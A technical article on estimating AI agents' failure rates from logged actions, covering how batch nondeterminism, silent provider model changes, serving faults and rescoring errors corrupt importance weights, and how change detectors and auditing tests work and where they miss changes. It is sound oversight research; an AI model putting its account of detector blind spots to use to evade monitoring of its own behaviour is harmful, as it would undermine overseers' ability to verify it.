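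The averaged estimate is correct here, but it depends on about eight deletions and on knowing the 0.008 figure. Thinking Machines Lab could count how often each continuation occurred because it sent the same prompt 1,000 times. In an agent log most histories occur once, so the evaluator would have to estimate the probability from similar cases. Strehl and colleagues do this with a regression and raise any estimate below a chosen floor to that floor, which keeps the weights manageable. With a floor of 0.05, the weight of a deletion would fall from 25 to 4 and the estimated failure rate from 0.2 to 0.032. They note that the floor leads to underestimates. Underestimating is cautious when the outcome is advertising revenue but unsafe when it is failure.

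The assumption about load also becomes more important. Suppose the agent picks delete only in the busiest 0.8% of batches, and a deletion causes harm one time in ten under that load but every time otherwise. The true failure rate is still almost 0.2, but the estimate is 0.02 because all the logged deletions come from the conditions in which they are least dangerous. An evaluator has no data on deletions in ordinary conditions that would reveal the error.

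Batch variation is also a poor substitute for sampling because it changes the greedy choice only at near-ties. If a change of batch shifts the log of the ratio between two actions' probabilities by at most 0.05, greedy decoding can switch only when the runner-up has at least 95% of the top action's probability. The logged data may then contain both of those actions, but nothing about an action to which the old agent gave a probability of 0.1. Short tool calls may not vary at all, given that 1,000 answers about Feynman agreed for their first 102 tokens.

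Top-p sampling can cause a milder form of the same problem. In the running example at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, rounding decides whether delete remains available. Suppose it remains available in half of the batches. In those batches, the conditional probabilities give the correct rate of 0.2. In the other half, delete has probability zero and the estimate is zero, so the overall estimate is 0.1. Using an averaged probability of 0.05 would restore the estimate to 0.2, but only if load is unrelated to harm.

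Batch-invariant kernels remove these fluctuations. For an agent that samples, the conditional and averaged probabilities become equal, and an evaluator with the same deployment can recompute them exactly. A greedy agent, however, then always takes the same action after the same history, so its log contains no alternatives to reweight. An operator who wants to reuse the log for a different agent therefore needs the original agent to sample its actions.

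## Unannounced changes to the served model

The examples so far assumed that one model produced the whole log. A company that runs its agent through a hosted service cannot count on this, because it controls only the model name it sends with each request. The provider can change what runs behind that name without telling customers.

A provider may point a model name such as `gpt-4o` at a newer model. A dated snapshot name such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` implies that the model will stay the same, but even if the weights do, the provider may still change the precision or the serving software. The *model version* is the exact weights, precision and serving software behind a name at a given moment. A large deployment (the machines and programs that process requests) can run several versions at once.

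*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual reasons a served model changes. A provider may train the model further, for example to block newly discovered attacks, or *quantise* it, which means storing the weights with fewer bits to save money. It may also install new kernels or move to different graphics processors. The system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's text, is also part of the logging policy. In 2025, xAI's model Grok was served to users of the platform X with a modified system prompt on three occasions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

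Sometimes a provider replaces the whole model. In January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found the change in the company's public changelog and report it in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. A log that stores only the requested model name would not record the switch.

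### Several logging policies under one name

Let $v$ stand for the model version and $q_v(h)$ for the share of requests with history $h$ that version $v$ handled during the logging period. The probability of an action under that name is then a mixture:

$$\mu(a \mid h) = \sum_v q_v(h)\, \mu_v(a \mid h)$$

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the two-version form of this formula to describe a dishonest provider that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. The same form applies equally well to an ordinary model update halfway through a log.

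Suppose the file-handling agent started on version A, with the familiar probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for read, write and delete. Halfway through the log, the provider switched to version B, which has probabilities of 0.68, 0.3 and 0.02. In 1,000 decisions, the agent made about 50 deletions before the switch and 10 after it. The new agent to be evaluated deletes with probability 0.2, so its true failure rate is 0.2. The estimate depends on which probability the evaluator puts under each logged deletion:

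| Denominator for a deletion | Weight | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the version that drew it, 0.1 or 0.02 | 2 or 10 | 0.2 |
| Mixture probability, 0.06 | 3.33 | 0.2 |
| Rescored with version A, 0.1 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Rescored with version B, 0.02 | 10 | 0.6 |

Rescoring the whole log with one version $r$ multiplies each action's contribution by $\mu(a \mid h)/\mu_r(a \mid h)$. An evaluator who uses the log later can usually access only the current version. Rescoring with it makes the new agent look too dangerous if the provider's update made the old agent more cautious, as here, and too safe if the update made the old agent more reckless.

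Probabilities that the server reported at the time remain valid across the switch. The last section's proof for batch states also applies here under the same conditions, with the model version in place of the batch state. The evaluator does not need to know that a switch happened, or when. But an update can also change what the server reports, as when vLLM moved from processed to raw values, and the log may then no longer contain the sampling probability.

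The mixture probability has a lower variance in this example (0.63 per record, against 1.16), but it requires the shares $q_v(h)$. Like the averaged probability for batch states, it also fails if the version is related to how harmful an action is. This is more likely here because different versions usually run in different periods, so anything else that changed between the two halves of the log, such as the users, the tools or the backups, can bias the estimate.

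How the provider assigns versions to requests also matters for trajectories. If the provider picks a version at random for every request, the probability of two deletions in a row is 0.06², or 0.0036. If it keeps each trajectory on one version, the probability is the average of 0.1² and 0.02², or 0.0052. In the second case, an evaluator who multiplies the mixture probabilities step by step would overstate the contribution of trajectories with two deletions by 44%. Multiplying the probabilities the server reported at each step is correct in both cases.

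### Watching log-probabilities for a change

An evaluator without reported probabilities needs to know whether the model changed while the log was being recorded. Chauvin and colleagues detect such changes with *logprob tracking*, which sends the single-letter prompt "x" and requests one token of output with the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. Batch noise makes these values fluctuate even when the model has not changed, so the method compares two groups of $N$ responses rather than two single responses.

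For each token $i$ that appears in either group, it averages the log-probabilities within each group. When a token is missing from a response's list of top candidates, the method fills in the lowest value on that list. The test statistic is the average gap between the groups:

$$S = \frac{1}{n_{\text{tok}}} \sum_i \left| \bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)} \right|$$

A permutation test then shows whether $S$ is unusually large. It pools the $2N$ responses, splits them at random into two new groups of $N$, and recalculates $S$. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of random splits for which $S$ is at least as large as the original value. If the model has not changed, the original grouping is just another random split, so its $S$ should not be unusually large.

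To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues created 58 variants of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made some variants by further training on real chat conversations, others by setting a fraction of the weights to zero, and others by adding random noise to every weight. The changes ranged from drastic to tiny, and the least training was one step on one conversation. With ten responses in each group, logprob tracking separated the variants from the originals with an average score of 0.915 (chance is 0.5). It could detect even one step of ordinary fine-tuning, but LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters, was harder to detect. For one of the models, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

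A test based on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878. Its 95% interval overlaps with that of logprob tracking, so it is uncertain which method is more accurate overall. But at GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring for a year costs 14 cents with logprob tracking and $332 with the algebra questions.

The low cost allowed hourly monitoring of 189 *endpoints* (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for more than four months in 2025:

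| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years observed | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 18 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 0.8 | 71 |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 0 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 8 |
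| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 37 | 42.8 | 0.86 | 189 |

If changes arrived at random at the average rate, a three-month log would have a 19% chance of spanning at least one. The individual rows are based on few events, and even OpenAI's count of zero changes is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint-year. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with openly available weights, so the published weights may not be the ones that served the logged requests.

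These rates probably leave out many changes that would matter for importance weighting. To avoid false alarms, the field study counted a change only if $S$ exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. For the three tool calls in the running example, the switch from version A to version B gives gaps of 0.13, 0 and 1.61, which average 0.58. This is below the 1.0 threshold, even though the switch cut the probability of a deletion to a fifth and made the estimate rescored with version B three times too high.

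### Detectors that need only text

Many services do not return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Other methods compare the returned text instead.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) reported an early audit of this kind in *Model Equality Testing*. In the summer of 2024, they collected answers from 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models and compared them with answers from the published weights. Their test measures how many characters differ between answers to the same prompt, and checks whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source. It flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. At the time, only two of the nine providers disclosed optimisations that alter a model's outputs. One of them, Together AI, mentioned quantisation, and none of its endpoints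 failed the test.

Zhu and colleagues' test needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint, which makes it cheaper and harder for a dishonest provider to recognise. The auditor generates 100 answers to the same prompt with a trusted local copy of the model. The auditor then scores each answer by how far down the local model's ranking its tokens lie, and notes where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 local scores. If the two models are the same, the endpoint's score is equally likely to fall anywhere from lowest to highest, so its positions should spread evenly over many prompts, and clustering indicates that the models differ.

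With 100 prompts, the test often detected models quantised to 4 bits. For two of the three models quantised to 8 bits, it raised an alarm in about 5% of trials, which is its false-alarm rate. An operator could therefore pass the test while serving weights other than the published ones. The method also requires a local copy of the model, so it does not work for closed models.

Chauvin and colleagues removed both requirements in their 2026 paper. Their detector uses *border inputs*, prompts after which the model's two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, the model sometimes answers such a prompt with one token and sometimes with the other, as Thinking Machines Lab's model did with "Queens" and "New York City". Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the output settles on one token. The auditor finds border inputs by sending many short prompts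 three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. Each check then needs only five of these prompts, sent three times each. On an extended version of the benchmark with altered models, the detector scored 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 per year.

Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found 8 lasting changes, including Together AI's switch to the larger Mistral model. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the 2025 study. The endpoints and detection rules differed between the studies, so this doesn't show that changes became more frequent. Only the Together AI change could be confirmed from a provider's public record.

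### What a detected change proves

All of these tests detect a change in the distribution of outputs, but they cannot distinguish new weights from other causes. At one endpoint run by Chutes, the decoded tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider altered the tokeniser, the component that translates between text and tokens. Zhu and colleagues found that Gao's test always flagged a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face because the service dropped the space at the start of every answer. When they restored the space, the test flagged the model in only 21% of trials.

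Confirming a weight change requires information from the provider that is often unavailable. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

If a new kernel, a new system prompt or new weights changed the probability of a deletion, the old probability is the wrong denominator for off-policy evaluation, whichever change caused it. The cause matters more to an evaluator who wants to rescore the log, because a new system prompt is easier to reconstruct than weights that the provider has discarded.

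A detected change also does not show that the agent has become more dangerous. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relation between how much two endpoints' code differed and how much their accuracy differed on programming tasks. Conversely, the first token after the prompt "x" may stay the same while behaviour deep in a task changes. After an alarm, the evaluator should be cautious and analyse the records before and after it separately, because the log may contain more than one logging policy.

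### Anthropic's three serving faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September. A customer could have logged the correct model name, temperature and top-p for every request and still ended up with the wrong action probabilities.

From August 5, the first fault misrouted about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a context window of one million tokens. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing increased this share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. Routing was "sticky", meaning that after one misrouted request, a user's follow-up requests would probably go to the same wrong server. About 30% of users of the coding agent Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and completed the rollout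 on its own platform on September 16.

If an evaluator rescores such a log with the main version, the error is bounded only on the low side. If a share $q$ of requests went elsewhere, then $\mu \ge (1-q)\,\mu_{\text{main}}$ for every action, so the estimate for a single decision converges to at least $(1-q)V$. At the worst hour's share, the estimate could be at most 16% too low. This assumes that the main version's probabilities are exact and that the route affects outcomes only through the choice of action.

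No such limit exists in the other direction. When failures are rare, a small share of misrouted requests can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose the main version deletes a file once in 1,000 decisions, the misconfigured servers once in 10, and the new agent twice in 1,000. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the estimated failure rate is 0.0036, almost twice the true rate of 0.002. With 16% misrouted, it is 0.034, or 17 times the true rate.

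The lower limit on the estimate falls as trajectories get longer. If each of 50 requests independently has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, the estimate can be as low as 67% of the true rate. If the chance is 16%, the limit is practically zero. With perfectly sticky routing, the single-decision limit would still hold, because each trajectory would stay on one kind of server throughout.

The second fault corrupted the probabilities themselves. On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that run on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. A performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to a token that rarely fits, such as a Thai word in an English answer or an obvious syntax error in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. The sampler drew from the corrupted probabilities, so a correct log must contain them.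 An evaluator who rescored the text on a repaired server might find a probability of 0.0001 for a token that the faulty server drew with probability 0.5. Using the rescored value would make the weight 5,000 times too large.

The third fault was in the sampler. New sampling code, deployed on August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both dates), exposed a bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned wrong results and could drop the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it also affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 traffic.

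If this happened to the file-handling agent, the sampler would discard read and rescale the other two calls, giving write a probability of 0.75 and delete 0.25. The log would still show a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.99, so an evaluator would calculate a probability of 0.1 for a deletion. If the bug affected every request, the estimated failure rate would be 0.5 instead of 0.2. If it affected one request in ten, the estimate would be 0.23. Using probabilities recorded after the faulty step would give the correct 0.2, but only because the discarded call, read, is harmless.

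Fixing the bug changed the sampler again. Anthropic switched to an exact method and higher precision, and noted that the sampler might now treat tokens near the top-p threshold slightly differently. A log that runs from July to October 2025 could contain actions from the original sampler, the faulty one and a repaired one that differs from both.

Customers learned about these faults late. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), reported on September 12 that the company had found the causes, and the postmortem followed on September 17, six weeks after the first fault began. Anthropic's own evaluations had missed the problem, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. External monitoring would also have had trouble detecting the first fault, because when 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the chance that at least one of 24 hourly test requests reaches a wrong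 server is only 18%.

Anthropic also states in the postmortem that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. A log can therefore contain several logging policies even if the provider never deliberately changes the model.

### OpenAI's system fingerprint

Providers could solve part of this problem by labeling each response with the version that produced it. OpenAI (2023) introduced such a label, `system_fingerprint`, which identifies the combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration behind the response. If the value changes, customers can tell that something on the provider's side might have changed too.

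The fingerprint is less informative than a version number. It also changes when the customer alters the request parameters, so a different value does not prove that the weights changed. OpenAI says that requests with the same seed, parameters and fingerprint will mostly, but not always, produce identical outputs, so a matching value does not prove that the probabilities were the same. The fingerprint is opaque, and an evaluator cannot use it to restore the configuration it refers to. In off-policy evaluation, it is mainly useful for grouping log records that probably came from the same configuration.

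OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page marks both the fingerprint and the seed parameter as deprecated, and its sample response from GPT-6 Astra does not include a fingerprint. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide still recommends both for reproducible outputs. Someone with an older log can use any fingerprints it contains, but an operator designing a new log should not rely on receiving them.

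Other providers offer no firmer guarantee. Microsoft describes its service's fingerprint in similar terms, and Cohere warns that model updates may stop a seed from reproducing earlier results.

### Which agent a safety certificate describes

A change in the old agent's model affects the denominators, and correctly reported probabilities account for it. A change in the new agent's model is a different problem, because the estimate describes only the version that was running when the evaluator computed the numerators. If the provider updates the model a week later, the certificate still describes the earlier version.

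If the new agent's model changes while the evaluator is still computing numerators, the evaluator can certify an agent that nobody deployed. Suppose the change raises the agent's probability of a deletion from 0.2 to 0.3. If half of the numerators come from each version, the estimated failure rate is 0.25, which is too high for the earlier version and too low for the one now in use.

How much a change can matter depends on the length of the task. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference, after any history, between the probabilities that the two versions give to the same set of actions. Over $T$ decisions, the failure rates $V$ and $V'$ of the two versions satisfy

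$$|V' - V| \le T\delta$$

provided that both versions face the same environment. Suppose the evaluator has shown that the earlier version fails in at most 0.5% of trajectories, each with 50 decisions, and wants to certify a limit of 1%. The certificate carries over to the new version if $\delta$ is at most 0.0001. But ruling out a new action with that probability, after just one history, takes about 30,000 draws without seeing it. The change detectors described above use far fewer requests per check, usually with prompts that have nothing to do with the agent's task. They can give an operator good reason to withdraw a certificate, but their silence is weak evidence for extending it.

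Uneven routing causes a similar problem even without an update. If the certified version handles 99.2% of trajectories and fails in at most 0.5% of them, and nothing is known about the other 0.8%, the overall failure rate could be as high as 1.3%. If each trajectory instead makes 50 requests, and each request has an independent 0.8% chance of reaching another version, about a third of trajectories contain at least one such request, and the certificate provides little information about those trajectories.

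The old log remains useful when the new agent changes. If the updated agent deletes with probability 0.3, the evaluator can recompute the numerators, give each deletion a weight of 3 instead of 2, and obtain the correct rate of 0.3 from the same records. This avoids new runs with real files but requires the updated agent's sampling probabilities and enough logged examples of the actions it now takes more often.

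A certificate should name a model version and a period, and lapse when the provider or a detector reports a change. An operator that runs open weights on its own servers can keep the certified version indefinitely. A customer of a hosted service can certify only the agent as it ran between two dates, and may have to revise even that claim if the provider discloses a fault weeks later.

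## Recomputing the probabilities with the same model

Many agent logs store the text an agent wrote but not the probability with which it was sampled. If the model version that wrote the text still exists, an evaluator can try to recover the probabilities by rescoring the text with that version. Researchers have measured how closely recomputed probabilities match the original sampling probabilities, mostly in reinforcement learning.

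### From saved text to a probability

Rescoring is faster than generation, because the evaluator already has all the tokens and can feed them in together. A single pass then returns scores for every position. The steps are:

1. Put together the exact tokens that the model had in its context, followed by the tokens it generated.
2. Run the model once over the whole sequence.
3. For each generated token, take the scores from the position just before it.
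4. Apply the decoding settings to those scores, in the order the server used.
5. Look up the generated token's probability and add up the logarithms over the string.

With $q$ for the token probabilities after all decoding settings, the result for a string $s$ is

$$\ln \hat\mu(s \mid h) = \sum_k \ln q(s_k \mid h, s_{<k})$$

If the file-handling agent writes a deletion as three tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.98 and 0.95, the string has a rescored probability of 0.093.

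Step 4 can assign a probability of zero to an action the agent took, which proves that part of the reconstruction is wrong. Suppose the agent ran with top-p 0.9 and the server computed 0.599 for read and 0.3 for write. These sum to 0.899, so delete stayed available, and the agent chose it. If rescoring gives 0.601 for read and the same 0.3 for write, the sum is 0.901, so top-p excludes delete and its probability becomes zero.

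| What the evaluator needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The old weights, in the precision the server used | The probabilities belong to a different model |
| The complete prompt, with system prompt, tool descriptions and formatting markers | The model scores the action in a context it never had |
| Any reasoning the agent wrote before the action | The model scores the action as if no reasoning had come first |
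| Token ids for prompt and response | The saved text may split into different tokens |
| The decoding settings and their order | The result is not the sampling probability |
| The serving software | Numerical differences remain |

The prompt is easy to get wrong because the server changes the customer's request before passing it to the model. It inserts markers between messages and converts the tool descriptions to text. Microsoft's documentation for Agent-lightning, a toolkit for training agents, warns that identical requests can produce substantially different tokens in different serving frameworks. Small omissions from the prompt can also greatly distort the estimate. If the old system prompt included an instruction to be careful with deletions and the evaluator leaves it out, the rescored probability of delete might be 0.25 instead of 0.1. The new agent's estimated failure rate would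 then be 0.08 instead of the true 0.2.

Missing reasoning is harder to repair. If $r$ is the reasoning text, the probability of the call given the visible history is

$$\mu(a \mid h) = \sum_r \mu(r \mid h)\,\mu(a \mid h, r)$$

Suppose the agent's reasoning concludes half the time that a file is disposable. The agent deletes the file with probability 0.18 when it reaches that conclusion and 0.02 when it doesn't, so the overall probability is 0.1. If an evaluator skips the reasoning and places the delete call directly after the prompt, the model might give the call a probability of 0.3, and the estimated failure rate would be 0.067. Some hosted services return only a summary of the reasoning, which can't replace the original because the model did not have the summary in its context when it chose the call.

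The evaluator could instead generate new reasoning texts with the old model and average the probability of delete over them. This works with enough texts, but the average goes into the denominator, so the estimate is too high when there are few. In this example, the estimate is 0.56 with one new text per record and 0.22 with ten.

### The same text as different tokens

A tokeniser splits a given text in one standard way, but a model can generate the same text in other ways. It might write "delete" as a single token or as "del" followed by "ete". vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* explains that when software turns tokens into text and later splits the text again, the tokens may change even though the characters are identical. NVIDIA's documentation on training agents through a text interface lists this among the causes of mismatched log-probabilities.

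Suppose the old agent writes "delete" as one token with probability 0.08 and as two tokens with probability 0.02. The saved text is the same in both cases, so rescoring assigns every deletion a probability of 0.08. If the new agent's total probability of deleting is 0.2, and the evaluator divides that by 0.08, each logged deletion gets a weight of 2.5. Deletions make up 10% of the old agent's actions, so the estimated deletion rate is 0.25 on average instead of 0.2. The error cancels if the numerator also counts only the one-token spelling and the new agent splits the word in the same share of its deletions as the old one.

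An agent's earlier turns may be tokenised differently when they are sent back to the model. With a text interface, the agent's software receives the model's reply as text and includes it in the next request, where the server tokenises it again. The model may therefore have produced "del" and "ete" in one turn but had the single token "delete" in its context in the next. Joining all the generated tokens into one long sequence would then create a context the model never had. Under the "token-in-token-out" principle in LMSYS (2026), the scoring program must evaluate the same tokens that the inference engine consumed and produced. A log must therefore store the prompt tokens for each call separately. vLLM now returns them, along with the response tokens, if the request sets `return_token_ids`.

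OpenAI's public interface does not return token ids, according to Microsoft's page, but it does return token counts. If retokenising the saved text gives a different count, the tokens are not the same as the original ones. An equal count is only weak evidence that they are the same.

### The clone test

In Landesberg and Narayan's rescoring test, the logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt, and the clone was the same model with the same prompt and a different seed. They started with 5,000 opening messages from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. They dropped 11 because the logging policy's rescored values failed a check, and another 28 because one of the policies under comparison lacked log-probabilities. The clone's effective sample size was 26% of the remaining 4,961, equivalent to only about 1,300 equally weighted records.

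The weights were also very uneven. Landesberg and Narayan estimate how fast the frequency of large weights falls off, using an index for which values below 2 imply infinite variance. The clone's index was 1.08. A few responses with enormous errors therefore probably caused much of the problem, more than we would expect if every token had a small error.

The result may even understate the problem. As the paper describes the method, both the numerator and the denominator came from rescoring the same logged response, so an error that occurs in both, such as a retokenisation that always gives the same wrong split, cancels in the ratio. The ratio therefore mostly measures disagreement between two scorings of one text, and both scores could be far from the probability with which the server sampled it.

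Landesberg and Narayan also define a region containing the 90% of the clone's own responses whose tokens have the highest average log-probability. About 90% of an identical policy's responses should fall in this region, but only 79.6% of the logging policy's did. With nearly 5,000 responses, chance variation is far too small to explain the gap. The service must have generated or scored the two sets of responses differently in some way other than the seed.

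The paper lists several possible causes: mismatched tokens, an interface that returns different values for the same request, a difference between the sampling and scoring distributions, and floating-point differences in the summed log-probabilities. The last must refer to differences in the individual values, because rounding errors from adding 500 log-probabilities in 32-bit arithmetic change the total by less than 0.01 even in the worst case. The experiment does not show how much each cause contributed.

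Landesberg and Narayan also concede that they cannot fully separate rescoring errors from poor coverage as reasons why importance weighting failed for the other models, but they argue that both contributed. They argue convincingly that if poor coverage had been the only problem, the clone would have scored close to 100%. They also argue that if rescoring errors had been the only problem, stabilising the weights should have improved the rankings more. This second argument is weaker because it assumes that stabilising the weights corrects rescoring errors.

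A rough calculation suggests that coverage mattered more than rescoring errors. The other three policies had effective sample sizes of 0.4% to 0.7%. If rescoring errors reduced these by the same factor as they did for the clone, and were unrelated to the true weights, perfect rescoring would have raised the sample sizes to between 1.5% and 2.7%, which is still too low to be useful.

### Stabilised weights are not corrected probabilities

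After stabilisation, the clone's effective sample size was 99.0%. Stabilisation fits weights that rise or fall steadily with an automated judge's quality score, mixes the fits to minimise the variance of the estimate, and rescales the result to average 1. The clone's rescoring errors are mostly unrelated to the judge's score, so the fit averages them out and leaves weights close to 1, the correct value for two identical policies.

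But the fit uses no new information about the old agent's probabilities, and it makes the weights more similar even when they should differ. If a judge gave all three tool calls in the running example the same score, every stabilised weight would be 1. The effective sample size would be 100%, but the estimated failure rate would be 0.1, half the true value.

If the weights were correct, a judge that recognised every deletion would do better, because the fit could then keep deletions apart from the other calls. But the judge could not correct wrong weights. With the unrecorded temperature of 0.5, the recorded weight of a deletion averages 2 when it should be 9.2, and stabilising starts from the recorded weight.

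### How far two programs disagree at the same weights

Reinforcement learning provides better measurements of rescoring error because its training engines routinely rescore tokens that an inference engine such as vLLM generated with the same weights.

The average gap can be very small. Li, Zhou and Lan removed other sources of error from their comparison, for instance by passing token ids between the programs. With vLLM running in BF16, a 16-bit number format, the gap on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B was below 0.001 nats per token. With an FP8 sampler, which stored its weights, activations and cached results in 8 bits, the gap was about 0.02 nats per token. Over long responses the FP8 errors added up to 8.9 nats, enough to make an importance weight wrong by a factor of about 7,300.

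Like other wrong denominators, rescored probabilities tend to be too small on average, although the one for a particular harmful action can be too small or too large.

The average gap between the programs can be small even when they disagree sharply on some tokens. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the average gap on Qwen3-1.7B was small in each training batch, but the largest gap was near 1.0. The paper defines the gap as a difference in log probability, so a gap of 1.0 means the two probabilities differ by a factor of 2.7. However, its text also describes the figure as a difference in probability, which would be a much larger disagreement. The paper also gives an example from Qwen3-8B, using greedy decoding in BF16. After "The problem states", vLLM chose "that", while the training engine gave a probability of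 0.56 to a colon and a line break.

Yao, Liu and colleagues had earlier found tokens that vLLM gave a probability of 1 and the training engine gave a probability of 0. Part of the gap they found between the engines arose because vLLM's V1 engine did not then return the adjusted probabilities it sampled from.

In *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a user on vLLM's forum published the code and results of a small test comparing vLLM with Hugging Face's standard implementation. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model in BF16, the probabilities differed by 0.006 on average and by 0.089 at most. One token had a probability of 0.512 in vLLM and 0.548 in Hugging Face's implementation. The relative errors in the log-probabilities averaged 5% and reached 38% in BF16, but the user found that they were below 1% in 32-bit arithmetic. Two prompts and one model are limited evidence,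 but an evaluator with a downloaded model would be making the same comparison.

Much of this comes from number formats. BF16 rounds with a relative error of up to 0.4%, eight times that of FP16, the other common 16-bit format. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compares two ways of computing attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two methods gave token scores that agreed to within 0.0001. In BF16, the largest difference across the vocabulary averaged 2.08, and the highest-scoring token changed on 8.0% of prompts. So two programs that load the same weights in the same format can produce different scores if they implement attention differently.

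How the software groups a prompt's tokens can also change the computed probabilities. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (2026) reports differences of up to 0.37 in log-probability between matched BF16 runs on the same text, and about 0.00006 in 32-bit arithmetic. Its models, unusually, apply the same layers repeatedly, which may amplify rounding errors.

An evaluator gets the closest match by rescoring in the same number format and with the same software as the old server. If that server ran in BF16, its rounding errors affected which actions it sampled, so they are part of the logging policy. Rescoring in 32 bits gives a worse match because it removes the scorer's rounding errors but not the sampler's.

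### Where the errors fall

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive an exact relation between a token's probability and the size of its rescoring error. Let $d$ be the rescored log-odds of a token minus its log-odds under the sampler, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Then

$$\frac{\hat\mu}{\mu} = \hat\mu + (1-\hat\mu)\,e^{d}$$

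They measured $d$ on a mixture-of-experts model and found that its distribution hardly depends on how confident the model is. The error in the ratio therefore depends strongly on confidence. With $d = 0.1$, the ratio is off by 0.01% for a token with a rescored probability of 0.999 and by 9.5% for one with a rescored probability of 0.1.

Most tokens in a tool call are brackets, quotation marks and field names that the model writes with near certainty, and they contribute almost nothing to the error. Nearly all of the error comes from the few tokens that determine what the call does, such as the tool's name or a file path. This is a problem for safety estimates, because rare harmful actions begin with an improbable token. If $d$ is 0.1 for the name of the delete tool, the estimated failure rate falls from 0.2 to 0.183.

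$d$ also depends on the type of model. On a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, $d$ stayed close to zero, as expected from BF16 rounding. On the mixture-of-experts model, most values were also small, but some were extreme. Yu and colleagues attribute much of this tail to routing, because a tiny numerical difference can send a token to different experts in the two programs, and the results then diverge through all later layers. The tail became heavier as more layers were routed differently. An evaluator can avoid these routing differences by recording which experts the server used and forcing the same choice when rescoring, but ordinary agent logs do not contain that information.

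Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *QaRL* that a full-precision scorer drifts further from a quantised sampler as responses get longer. Quantised samplers also occasionally produced garbled tokens in long responses, and the very low probabilities of these tokens led to extreme ratios. They reduced the mismatch, but did not remove it, by running the training engine's forward pass in the same low-bit arithmetic as the sampler. An evaluator should likewise rescore a quantised agent with the quantised weights, even if the original ones are available.

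*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* presents an inference engine whose log-probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. It uses the training engine's model code and kernels and adds numbers in a fixed order. But the operator has to choose such an engine before the agent runs.

Their training experiments also show how a rescoring error can go unnoticed. In one run, the training engine recomputed the old probabilities and used them as the denominators of the probability ratios. The usual measures of distance between the new and old policies stayed close to those of the error-free run for about 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. The training engine had computed both the numerators and the denominators, so comparing them could not show that the inference engine had sampled from a different distribution.

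Rescoring can also produce no usable probabilities. In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), all 1,444 log-probabilities for three 12-billion-parameter models were "not a number" because values inside the models exceeded the range of FP16. The software raised no error. An evaluation program that skips invalid values would have dropped every record.

### Separating numerical error from a change of weights

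When a recorded and a rescored probability disagree, the cause may be the scoring software or a change in the model. Li, Zhou and Lan separate the two with one additional pass. Let $q$ be the probability that the sampler reported, $p_{\text{old}}$ the probability that the evaluator's software computes with the old weights, and $p_{\text{new}}$ the one it computes with the current weights. Then

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{q} = \underbrace{\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{weight change}} + \underbrace{\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

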